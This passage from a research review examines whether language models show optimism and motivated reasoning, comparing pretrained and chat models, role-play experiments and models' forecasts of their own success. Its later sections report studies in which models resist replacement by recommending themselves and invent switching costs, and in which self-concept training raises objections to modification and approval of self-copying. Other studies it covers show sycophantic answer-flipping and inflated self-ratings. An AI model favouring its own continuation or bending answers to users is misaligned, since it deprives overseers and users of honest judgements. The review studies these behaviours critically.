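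Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the direction of the bias in a way that depends on the model family. The Llama results fit this conclusion well, since all four chat models have positive scores regardless of their scores before post-training. The Qwen results fit less well, because two chat models have clearly or slightly positive scores, two have clearly negative ones, and one is almost exactly at zero. Post-training moved the Qwen models' scores in the same direction but did not determine whether they ended up positive or negative.

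Their description of the changes is also misleading. They write that Qwen's training "compresses" the bias in all five pairs, which would mean that the scores moved closer to zero. Three did, but Qwen3-1.7B went from −12.4 to −21.4 and Qwen3-4B from +0.4 to −15.5. They partly correct this by saying that the shift is best read as a move towards less optimism, but they repeat the word in their discussion. They also write that Llama's training "amplifies" optimism, although three of the four pretrained Llama models had negative scores and so showed no optimism by their measure. The smallest one's score moved much closer to zero.

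The missing answers matter most for Mistral. Each pretrained model was asked two questions about each of 60 scenarios, ten times per question, and Mistral gave only about 130 usable responses out of a possible 1,200. These may come from an unrepresentative set of scenarios. The two larger Llama models lost about 40% of their answers, mostly because they didn't follow the required format. Cho and Koshiyama say that the failures were unrelated to whether the question was about a good or a bad outcome, which makes the missing answers less of a concern, but failures could still have been more common in some scenarios than in others. Leaving out all three models doesn't change the main pattern, because the bias still rose sharply in the two remaining Llama models and fell in all the Qwen models.

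It is harder to establish what a pretrained model's numbers represent. Because Skew is the sum of two estimates minus 100, a model's average answer is 50 plus half its score. Pretrained Llama-3.2-1B gave an average answer of about 33%, and the chat version about 54%. Gemma's average went from about 41% to 68%. A model that answered "68" to every question would get the same score as Gemma's chat version. Llama-3.2-1B is a very small model, and its pretrained version may just have been producing the digits that tend to follow that kind of prompt. The increase in Skew from the pretrained to the chat version also shrinks steadily as the Llama models get larger, from 41 points to 15, partly because the smallest model's pretrained score was unusually low.

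The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the statistics suggest. Cho and Koshiyama treat each pair as a coin toss and report a probability of 1/32 that all five Qwen models would move down by chance, and 1/16 that all four Llama models would move up. The second figure is above the usual threshold of 1/20. They also state no reason for expecting either direction beforehand, and the chance that all of a family's models would move in the same direction, whether up or down, is twice as high, at 1/16 for Qwen and 1/8 for Llama.

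Results from models in the same family are not independent. Four of the five Qwen models belong to the Qwen3 generation, and developers usually train models of one generation with similar data and methods. If something in Qwen3's training lowers the numbers a model gives, it will probably do so in all four, and testing a fifth size would add little. The evidence that developers' methods set the direction of the bias therefore comes from only four developers, two of them represented by only one model each.

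Cho and Koshiyama only guess at what those methods did, and they say so. They suggest that Qwen's rewards put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, while Gemma learned to imitate a larger conversational model. They describe both Qwen and Llama as using DPO. If both did, preference training itself can't explain why the two families moved in opposite directions, but differences in what the preferences favoured might. A reward for confidence wouldn't explain the Llama results on its own, because greater certainty alone shouldn't raise Skew.

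Cho and Koshiyama compared only the first and last versions of each model. Running their scenarios on the Olmo 3 checkpoints would show whether Skew changes during instruction tuning, preference training or the final round of reinforcement learning.

### Following hints

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did compare training stages, but they studied a different weakness. They tested how easily a misleading cue could change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In some prompts, the user said which option they believed was correct. In others, the cue was an irrelevant fact, a set of wrongly answered examples, or an earlier reply that the model appeared to have written. They counted a change only if the model chose the right answer without the cue and the suggested wrong answer with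 it.

| Family | Flips, pretrained | Flips, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These differences are too large to be explained by the fact that a pretrained model may know fewer answers and so have fewer chances to flip. Gupta and colleagues report that, among questions OLMo-2 could answer, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the pretrained model to 57.7% after instruction tuning, the largest change between any two stages. Preference training came later, so it can't be the source of most of this susceptibility, at least in OLMo-2.

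The hint experiments behind the case for motivated reasoning gave chat models cues similar to those Gupta and colleagues used. If most pretrained models hardly respond to these cues, models probably learn to argue for a suggested answer when they are trained as assistants. An assistant that has learned to rely on whatever the user supplies may also give a high forecast to an owner who describes her shop very positively, even if the assistant has no general tendency towards optimism. However, the experiments are not fully comparable, because Gupta and colleagues asked for a single letter with no reasoning. They say that their findings may not apply to models that reason first.

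Qwen2.5-7B is an exception, since the pretrained version flipped more often than the chat version. Gupta and colleagues note that its developers had used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it. A model pretrained on a lot of assistants' writing may behave like an assistant even before post-training. They couldn't test this, but the same model appears among Cho and Koshiyama's eleven pairs, where its pretrained Skew of +14.6 was one of the highest. Some of that score may come from text shaped by chat models rather than from ordinary human text. As developers add more machine-written text to pretraining, comparing models before and after post-training will become less useful for measuring what people's writing contributes.

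Gupta and colleagues also gave the pretrained model the prompts on which the chat model had either flipped or resisted, and tried to use the pretrained model's activations to tell the two groups apart. Question difficulty alone might separate the groups, so they repeated this without the cue and compared the results. Most cues made almost no difference, but a direct suggestion from the user raised the AUC, the measure used for the earlier probes, by 17 points on average across four families. The pretrained models seem to have encoded the user's opinion without it affecting their answers.

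### Kinder and less human answers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, studied a bias that sounds closer to optimism. They asked models to answer survey questions about values as particular people would, then compared the answers with those of real people. They gave kinder or more socially approved options higher weights, which are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 when there are four options. If people's answers are evenly spread, their average weight is 0.625. A model that picks the kindest option 40% of the time and the next kindest 30%, 20% and 10% of the time averages 0.75. Its benevolence bias is the difference between the two averages, 0.125.

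The real biases were much smaller, with a mean of 0.027. They were largest on questions about avoiding harm and about socially desirable behaviour. The bias in the category that Li and colleagues call fairness optimism was only slightly positive on average.

They then compared Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction tuning. The bias increased at four of the five sizes (1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and fell slightly at 3 billion. They trace the bias to post-training in general because they couldn't separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training. Preference data are one plausible source. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that in two widely used datasets, the responses people preferred were more positive than the ones they rejected.

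The results for Qwen2.5-7B can be compared with Cho and Koshiyama's. After post-training, its survey answers became kinder, while its Skew fell from +14.6 to +9.0. The two scores probably measure different things, since they should have risen together if post-training made the model more positive about everything and both scores captured that. Saying that friends are very important is not a prediction, and a model can learn to express approved values while giving more cautious percentages.

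Li and colleagues used people's answers as their standard, so a growing benevolence bias means that the model is moving away from people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a general shift away from people in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses, and measured how well models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted each response. A model's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's response. The score is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 0.92 if it was 40%, so a lower score means a better prediction.

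Binz and colleagues found that the pretrained model predicted people better than the post-trained version in almost every comparison. The differences were small, with an average Cohen's d of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Cohen's d divides a difference by the spread of the scores, and 0.2 usually counts as a small effect. The gap has been growing, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The chat models' single most likely answer also matched people's choices less often, so the gap isn't only due to chat models giving more decisive answers.

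The Psych-201 average covers hundreds of experiments and doesn't isolate optimism, so it doesn't show that post-training weakens any optimism that models picked up from people. A model could also become less like people by becoming more optimistic than they are. CogBench found that RLHF made models slightly more humanlike, but it tested older models and used ten summary measures instead of individual choices. Whether post-training makes models more or less humanlike overall may therefore depend on how researchers measure it.

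The effect of later training depends on its purpose. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model that its developers had trained further on people's choices in earlier experiments. After this training, it predicted people's behavior better on tasks that weren't in its training data, with an average effect of 0.28. Post-training can therefore make a model more or less like people, and the developers of chat models are mostly not trying to make them err as people do.

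### A lasting pattern with one changed bias

Itzhak and colleagues traced models' biases mainly to pretraining, while the comparisons of pretrained and chat models show large effects of post-training. These findings seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. All twelve models in the dataset-swapping experiment had gone through instruction tuning, so anything that both datasets taught, such as answering the question or taking the user's word for things, would have affected every model and couldn't have distinguished one group from another. Gupta and colleagues' comparison detects that kind of change, but it can't show which pretrained model a chat model most resembles.

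The other part is arithmetic. Grouping models by 32 scores at once reveals very little about any one of them. Take two models from the same pretrained model that are 1.18 apart, the average in the experiment, and suppose that they have the same optimism score. If further training moved one of them by 0.2 on optimism and left its other 31 scores alone, the ordinary straight-line distance between them would become

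√(1.18² + 0.2²) = 1.20.

That is still well below 1.33, the average distance between models with different pretraining. The models would therefore still group by pretraining even if later training had caused the entire difference in their optimism.

We also have reason to expect post-training to influence a single tendency this much, because a pretrained model was trained on both hopeful and gloomy accounts of new shops and can produce either. In the earlier example of preference training, raters' slight preference for the warm answer raised its probability from 50% to 88%. If they had slightly preferred the cool answer instead, the warm answer's probability would have fallen to 12%. Two developers could therefore start from identical pretrained models and produce one optimistic model and one pessimistic one.

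This account also fits two findings about models' internals. Gupta and colleagues found a trace of the user's suggestion inside pretrained models, but the models seldom followed it. Berg and Kaiser found that pretrained models already distinguished good from bad, but that a hidden positive state began to affect their behavior mostly during preference training. In both cases, the models had learned a distinction from text, and later training increased its effect on their behavior.

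The role of pretraining text in optimism itself remains the least certain. Human writing leans positive, but the pretrained models in OptimismBench show no consistent lean, and their scores are a poor guide to what they would predict about a real shop. The effect of post-training is better established, because scores in two model families moved a long way in opposite directions. Post-training changed the size of the numbers the models gave for both good and bad outcomes, but the published figures for the eleven pairs don't show whether the numbers for good outcomes rose more than those for bad ones.

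## Whether the bias depends on what is desired and by whom

The most direct way to test for motivated reasoning is to keep the evidence the same and change only who wants which outcome. Suppose a model is given a shop's accounts and lease. If it estimates the chance of success at 75% when the hopeful owner asks and 50% when a rival shopkeeper asks, their wishes have probably affected the estimate. If both get 75%, the estimate may still be too high, but not because of what either of them wants.

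An estimate that follows someone's wishes may reflect habit or imitation rather than motivated reasoning. Preference training could teach a model to reassure whoever is asking, and novels could teach it that shopkeepers are hopeful. To show bias, a test must also use wishes that carry no information about the outcome. An owner's hope might suggest that she knows something good about the shop, and a model that raised its estimate for that reason would be reasoning sensibly.

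### Urns, hurricanes and football

Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test. They gave four models scenarios about a ball drawn from an urn, a hurricane approaching Florida, an American football match and a match of Quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books. Each prompt stated that simulations put the chance of the outcome at 25%, 50% or 75%, then asked for the model's own estimate, which an unbiased model could give by repeating the stated number.

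The researchers tested five levels of desirability. In the urn scenario, a blue ball could win or lose the player $10,000 or $100, or make no difference. In the sports scenarios, the spectator could be a passionate or casual supporter of either team, or neutral. The researchers also varied the model's role. They gave it no role, told it to imagine being in the situation, or told it to answer as Taylor, a 45-year-old professional living in Florida.

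When the models were given no role, their estimates stayed at the stated 50%. At least one no-role prompt still included stakes: in the published urn example, "you" will lose $10,000 if the ball is blue. Money alone therefore doesn't seem to have changed the models' answers.

Two models showed the full pattern, but only in sports. They raised their estimates for outcomes Taylor wanted and lowered them for outcomes Taylor didn't want.

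| Model and sport | Stated chance | Estimate when Taylor wanted the result | Estimate when Taylor strongly wanted the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, football | 50% | 66.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3, Quidditch | 50% | 62.5% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V3, Quidditch | 25% | 40.0% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V3, Quidditch | 75% | 82.5% | 26.0% |

Most of these shifts are between 7 and 17 points, but the last estimate is 49 points below the stated chance. DeepSeek may have instead given the chance that Taylor's own team would win, which was 25%.

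The role mattered as well as the wish. No model showed the full pattern unless it was playing Taylor, even though the prompts that told the model to imagine the situation described the same die-hard fan, for whom winning "would mean everything". This suggests that the models were portraying a fan rather than wanting a victory themselves.

In people, wishes should have more influence when the evidence is ambiguous. Yongsatianchot and Marsella tried to vary the ambiguity by attributing the stated chance to either 100 or 10,000 simulations, but it made no difference. With 100 simulations, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even the weaker evidence was only moderately ambiguous. The hurricane scenarios are also a weak test of desire. In the "desirable" version, the character had already paid to evacuate, but few people would want a hurricane to hit their home just to justify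 that expense.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the urn problem to ten models and tried harder to produce wishful thinking. Telling the models to consider human biases and let Taylor's emotions guide them was not enough. Three models showed the full pattern when the prompt added that Taylor felt "really hopeful about the outcome". Claude Opus 3 gave a blue ball a 65.7% chance when it would win money and a 35.5% chance when it would lose money. The corresponding figures were 61.5% and 38.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 52.5% and 45.0% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking.

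Opus 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 also raised their estimates in a tutorial round where Taylor had no money at stake, so the instruction to be hopeful was enough to raise them. Some of their answers mentioned feeling optimistic. Each model answered each prompt ten times, which gives a precise average for that prompt but doesn't show whether a different wording would have had the same effect.

### Political and professional roles

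A character with political views has a stronger reason to prefer one conclusion. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight models eight personas based on political and demographic attributes. The personas made models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

That result could have a simpler explanation, because a persona can make a model worse at a task for reasons unrelated to what the persona would want. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), giving a model the persona of a physically disabled person lowered its scores on reasoning problems by 33% on average, compared with an able-bodied persona. The disabled persona had no reason to want wrong answers, so stereotypes are a more likely cause.

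Dash and colleagues' other main result is better evidence. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret evidence about gun control correctly when the correct answer suited the persona's politics. This is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from 40% to 76%, for example. General incompetence can't explain this, because the same persona did better or worse depending on which conclusion was correct.

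However, a persona has beliefs as well as wishes. A model playing an opponent of gun control may expect gun control to fail and so misread a table showing that it works, whether or not the model wants it to fail. Psychologists raised the same objection to early studies of motivated reasoning in people. The urn task avoids this problem because political beliefs have no bearing on the color of the balls, and in that task a persona alone had no clear effect.

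Pate and colleagues repeated four political experiments on ten models without personas and found no human-like pattern. They call these "base" models, but all ten are ordinary chat models, so the results don't show whether motivated reasoning is present before post-training.

The replication is also less conclusive than it sounds. Only three of the ten models answered often enough for the researchers to analyse their opinions in all four experiments. In the experiment about an energy law, Claude 3 Haiku often declined to answer when the prompt tried to create a directional goal, so many of the most important answers were missing. Two other models partly resembled people in that experiment. GPT-4o mini's results had a correlation of 0.53 with the human results, which means that, ignoring ties, it put about three-quarters of all pairs of conditions in the same order as people did.

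This kind of correlation isn't a direct test of motivated reasoning either. The conditions differed in both the goal and which parties supported the law, so a model could match people by responding to the endorsements alone. A model could also reason towards its party's position but fail to match people because it reacted differently to everything else.

Pate and colleagues then repeated one experiment with personas that included party, ideology, age and income. The correlations with the human results stayed below 0.24, and none was statistically significant. This seems to conflict with Dash and colleagues' results, but the tasks were different. The repeated experiment tested whether casting doubt on the science of fracking and carbon nanotubes lowers support for them. The experiment about the energy law, in which people moved towards their own party's position, would have been a better test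 of personas with a party, but the original report of it didn't include the demographic data needed to construct them.

Other studies show that the role a model is given affects its judgement, but they don't show that wishes affect its estimates. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors and found that a juror's ideology strongly influenced how severe the verdict was. But severity depends partly on values, so two jurors can disagree about it without either being wrong about the facts. Emotional appeals from the defendant could also backfire, so a strong and obvious wish for acquittal did not reliably persuade the simulated jurors.

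*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) argues that when a model summarises a legal case in a role such as defence attorney and leaves out facts that hurt the client's side, this is motivated reasoning, not flattery. This selection resembles what Kunda described, but it is also what a defence attorney is supposed to do when summarising for the client's side. A stronger sign of motivated reasoning would be if the model, asked privately for the chance of a conviction, gave a lower figure as the defence than as the prosecution.

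### A stranger, a friend or the user

OptimismBench appears to test whether the bias depends on the person involved without using role-play, by changing the perspective from a stranger to "you" or a close friend. Skew changed by less than two points, so Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the bias does not come from a desire to please.

But the benchmark's usual instructions describe the model as an outside observer and "not a participant in the scenario", and Cho and Koshiyama don't mention removing them for this test. If the instructions were still there, the prompt described the model as both in the situation and outside it, which may have cancelled out the change.

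Measuring skew would also not have detected the effect of a wish that raised the estimate of a friend's success and lowered the estimate of failure by the same amount. The main text suggests that only two models were tested. The result is therefore weak evidence against flattery and almost no evidence about wishful thinking.

Models respond differently to a user's beliefs than to other people's. *BASIL* (2025) compared how models' estimates changed when the user stated a belief and when a third party did. The user's belief had a larger effect. Both statements gave the model someone's opinion, so the difference is a sign of sycophancy and not just of learning from what people think. But the experiment varied what the user believed, not what she wanted. An owner can hope that her shop will survive and still expect it to close. Someone testing for a motive would have to state the owner's hope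 and her expectation separately.

Another approach is to compare a model's estimates for "you" with its estimates for others, as Weinstein did with students. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes this comparison in its tests for 30 biases. Each test presents a management scenario in two versions that differ in one important respect. The score is generally the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one.

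Scores from likely and unlikely events are hard to compare. If a model gives its own project an 80% chance of success and another manager's 60%, the size of the score is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. If the estimates are 30% and 10%, it is 0.67, although the gap is still 20 points. The "self" is also a manager invented by the prompt, so the comparison is between two fictional people, one of whom the model is playing. Itzhak and colleagues used the same kind of two-version test and found optimism scores close to zero in their twelve models.

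### Forecasts of the model's own success

In the slot-machine games, Claude's asymmetry seemed to disappear when someone else was playing, so it makes sense to look for a similar bias in a model's forecasts about itself. A model has no health or career, but it can forecast whether it will succeed at a task.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. The researchers then offered the models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a correct solution and costing $1 for a wrong one. They chose tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, and told it how its earlier attempts had gone.

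All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, even after failing about half the tasks they attempted. Some still changed their decisions. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers, although its stated chances of success had fallen much less. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions.

Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference between Sonnet's estimates and its decisions to risk aversion. A model with a 70% chance of success would gain 40 cents on average from each contract, so refusing would require considerable risk aversion. Sonnet may instead have stated a higher probability than the one it acted on. In that case, part of the optimism would be in how the model reports its chances, not in what it expects.

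In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied harder, multi-step programming tasks. A second copy of the model estimated the chance of success at three points during each attempt, and a copy that reviewed the finished work gave another estimate.

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate 25% of the way through | 50% | 75% | Reviewing the finished work |
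|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

As with the start-ups, excessive certainty alone can't easily explain these errors, because most attempts failed and yet most estimates were too high. A constant wish to succeed doesn't fit the figures well either, because Claude was too pessimistic three-quarters of the way through and far too optimistic when it reviewed the finished work. Its doubts were also nearly as strong for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed.

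Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. As this would predict, reviewers gave solutions a lower chance of being correct when told to look for bugs. In one case, a reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being correct because it looked like similar code elsewhere. A reviewer told to find problems gave the same change 25%, because it found that another part of the program would still leave out the required information. A person can miss a fault because she didn't check for one, without wanting the work to be good.

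They also tested whether models favour their own work. GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. GPT's solutions were correct more often, so both models may have recognised better work rather than shown opposite biases. A fair test would have to show a model the same solution and change only who had supposedly written it.

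Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four possible answers to multiple-choice questions in either the model's turn or the user's turn of a conversation, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. When models stated a percentage, they were on average 18 points more confident if the answer was in their own turn than in the user's. The difference ranged from under 2 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 35 for the larger Qwen3 model.

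This comparison holds the evidence fixed, but it doesn't show that the model wants to be right. A person who rated her own answers this way might seem to want that, whereas the model didn't choose these answers. The researchers put them in its turn, and three of every four were wrong. The model may have learned that the assistant's answers in a conversation are usually correct, or that a user who proposes an answer often needs correcting, and either habit would produce the same difference.

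Models can also describe their character too favourably. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average but behaved altruistically 65.6% of the time. This gap could be vanity, as it might be in a person, but it could equally come from training chat models to describe themselves as helpful, which changes their descriptions more easily than their choices.

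The strongest evidence that a model's stake in a decision can change its judgement comes from Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They told models that an organisation was deciding whether to replace one AI system with another that scored up to five points higher on average. Each model saw the same test scores in two roles, as the existing system and as the replacement.

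The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was that system and replacing it when it was the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of the scenarios. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, but only 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model answering at random would reverse its advice this way 25% of the time, but it would favor the other system in both roles just as often. Migliarini and colleagues say that models almost never favored the other system in both roles, so chance can't explain most of the reversals.

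The pattern has several signs of motivated reasoning. It was strongest when the scores differed by less than two points and the right decision was debatable. Models in the role of the existing system mentioned switching costs and operational risks that weren't in the prompt, while models in the role of the replacement dismissed the same costs and called a small improvement a "critical competitive advantage". The bias weakened when the prompt described the new system as a continuation of the old one and grew when it described them as competitors.

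But the models were recommending a decision, not estimating a probability, and they may have understood the role as an instruction to argue for that side. The published example asks whether the best course is to "stick with your system", so a tendency to say yes might also contribute. Reasoning for longer reduced the bias. OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, reversed its advice in 69.8% of scenarios with little reasoning and 37.9% with a lot. If the model had been motivated to keep its place, it could have used the extra reasoning to defend its biased advice.

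An experimenter could apply the same idea to forecasts by showing a model another system's solution to a programming task and asking how likely it is to work. In one version, the model would earn $1 if the solution worked, and in the other, $1 if it failed. The model couldn't affect the result, so any difference between its estimates would come from the payment. None of these studies of a model's own success varied the stakes in this way.

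### Whether acting out a wish counts as having it

The clearest shifts in probability estimates came from models playing characters. Whether this counts as motivated reasoning depends on whether the motive is supposed to be the network's, the character's or the user's. An actor playing a gambler can predict a win with complete conviction on stage but refuse to bet his own money, because only the character is a wishful thinker.

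This comparison is limited because an actor has a life outside the play, while a chat model always answers as some character, even if only the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. If the assistant's hopes for a user affected how it weighed the evidence about her shop, she would get a biased forecast whether or not the network "really" shared those hopes. On the functional definition, a motive that lasts only as long as the role still counts as a motive.

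A model can also portray a wishful thinker without being one. It might estimate the chance at 50%, adjust for fans' tendency to be optimistic, and answer 65%. Kunda's account suggests a way to tell the difference. A person with a motive tries to build a case that would convince someone neutral, so a fan would cite her team's strong defence rather than her hopes. Some of Yongsatianchot and Marsella's models instead mentioned feeling optimistic, which is more like a performance. The invented switching costs in Migliarini and colleagues' experiment are closer to motivated reasoning, because the models presented them as reasons that anyone should accept.

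Roles can also change a model's answers through stereotypes. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), models predicted much better results when playing experts and worse ones when playing ordinary people, although their accuracy hardly changed. Ordinary people want to do well too, so the difference must come from the models' assumptions about how well such people perform. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models dividing goods among several people sometimes favoured the person they were playing and sometimes sacrificed that person's share. This inconsistency suggests that a stake in the outcome is not enough to create a motive.

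Models may also be bad at inferring what a character would want. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested seven model families on human motives in 200 detailed situations and found that even the best fell short of people. The models tended to portray people as too rational and too idealistic. Most of the models that were asked about Taylor may therefore have given the stated odds because they were playing someone more sensible than a real fan. If so, we can learn little from their answers about whether wishes can affect a model's reasoning.

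An experimenter could try to separate the performance from the belief by asking the model to step out of the role. After Taylor says 66.5%, the experimenter could ask for the model's own estimate, or have it place a bet for a user who has no favourite team. A return to 50% would suggest that the model had kept track of the real odds. If it still gave 66.5%, the character's wish might have affected more than the performance, or the model might be repeating its earlier answer. Asking in a new conversation that included Taylor's reasoning but not the number would help to rule out repetition.

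The distinction becomes less clear when developers train a character into a model instead of describing it in a prompt. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model on a description of itself can make it object more often to being modified and approve more often of copying itself, even when the description includes no goals or preferences. But the study measured only the preferences that models stated in imaginary scenarios, not their forecasts. A model that says it would rather not be replaced may still accurately estimate the chance that it will be.
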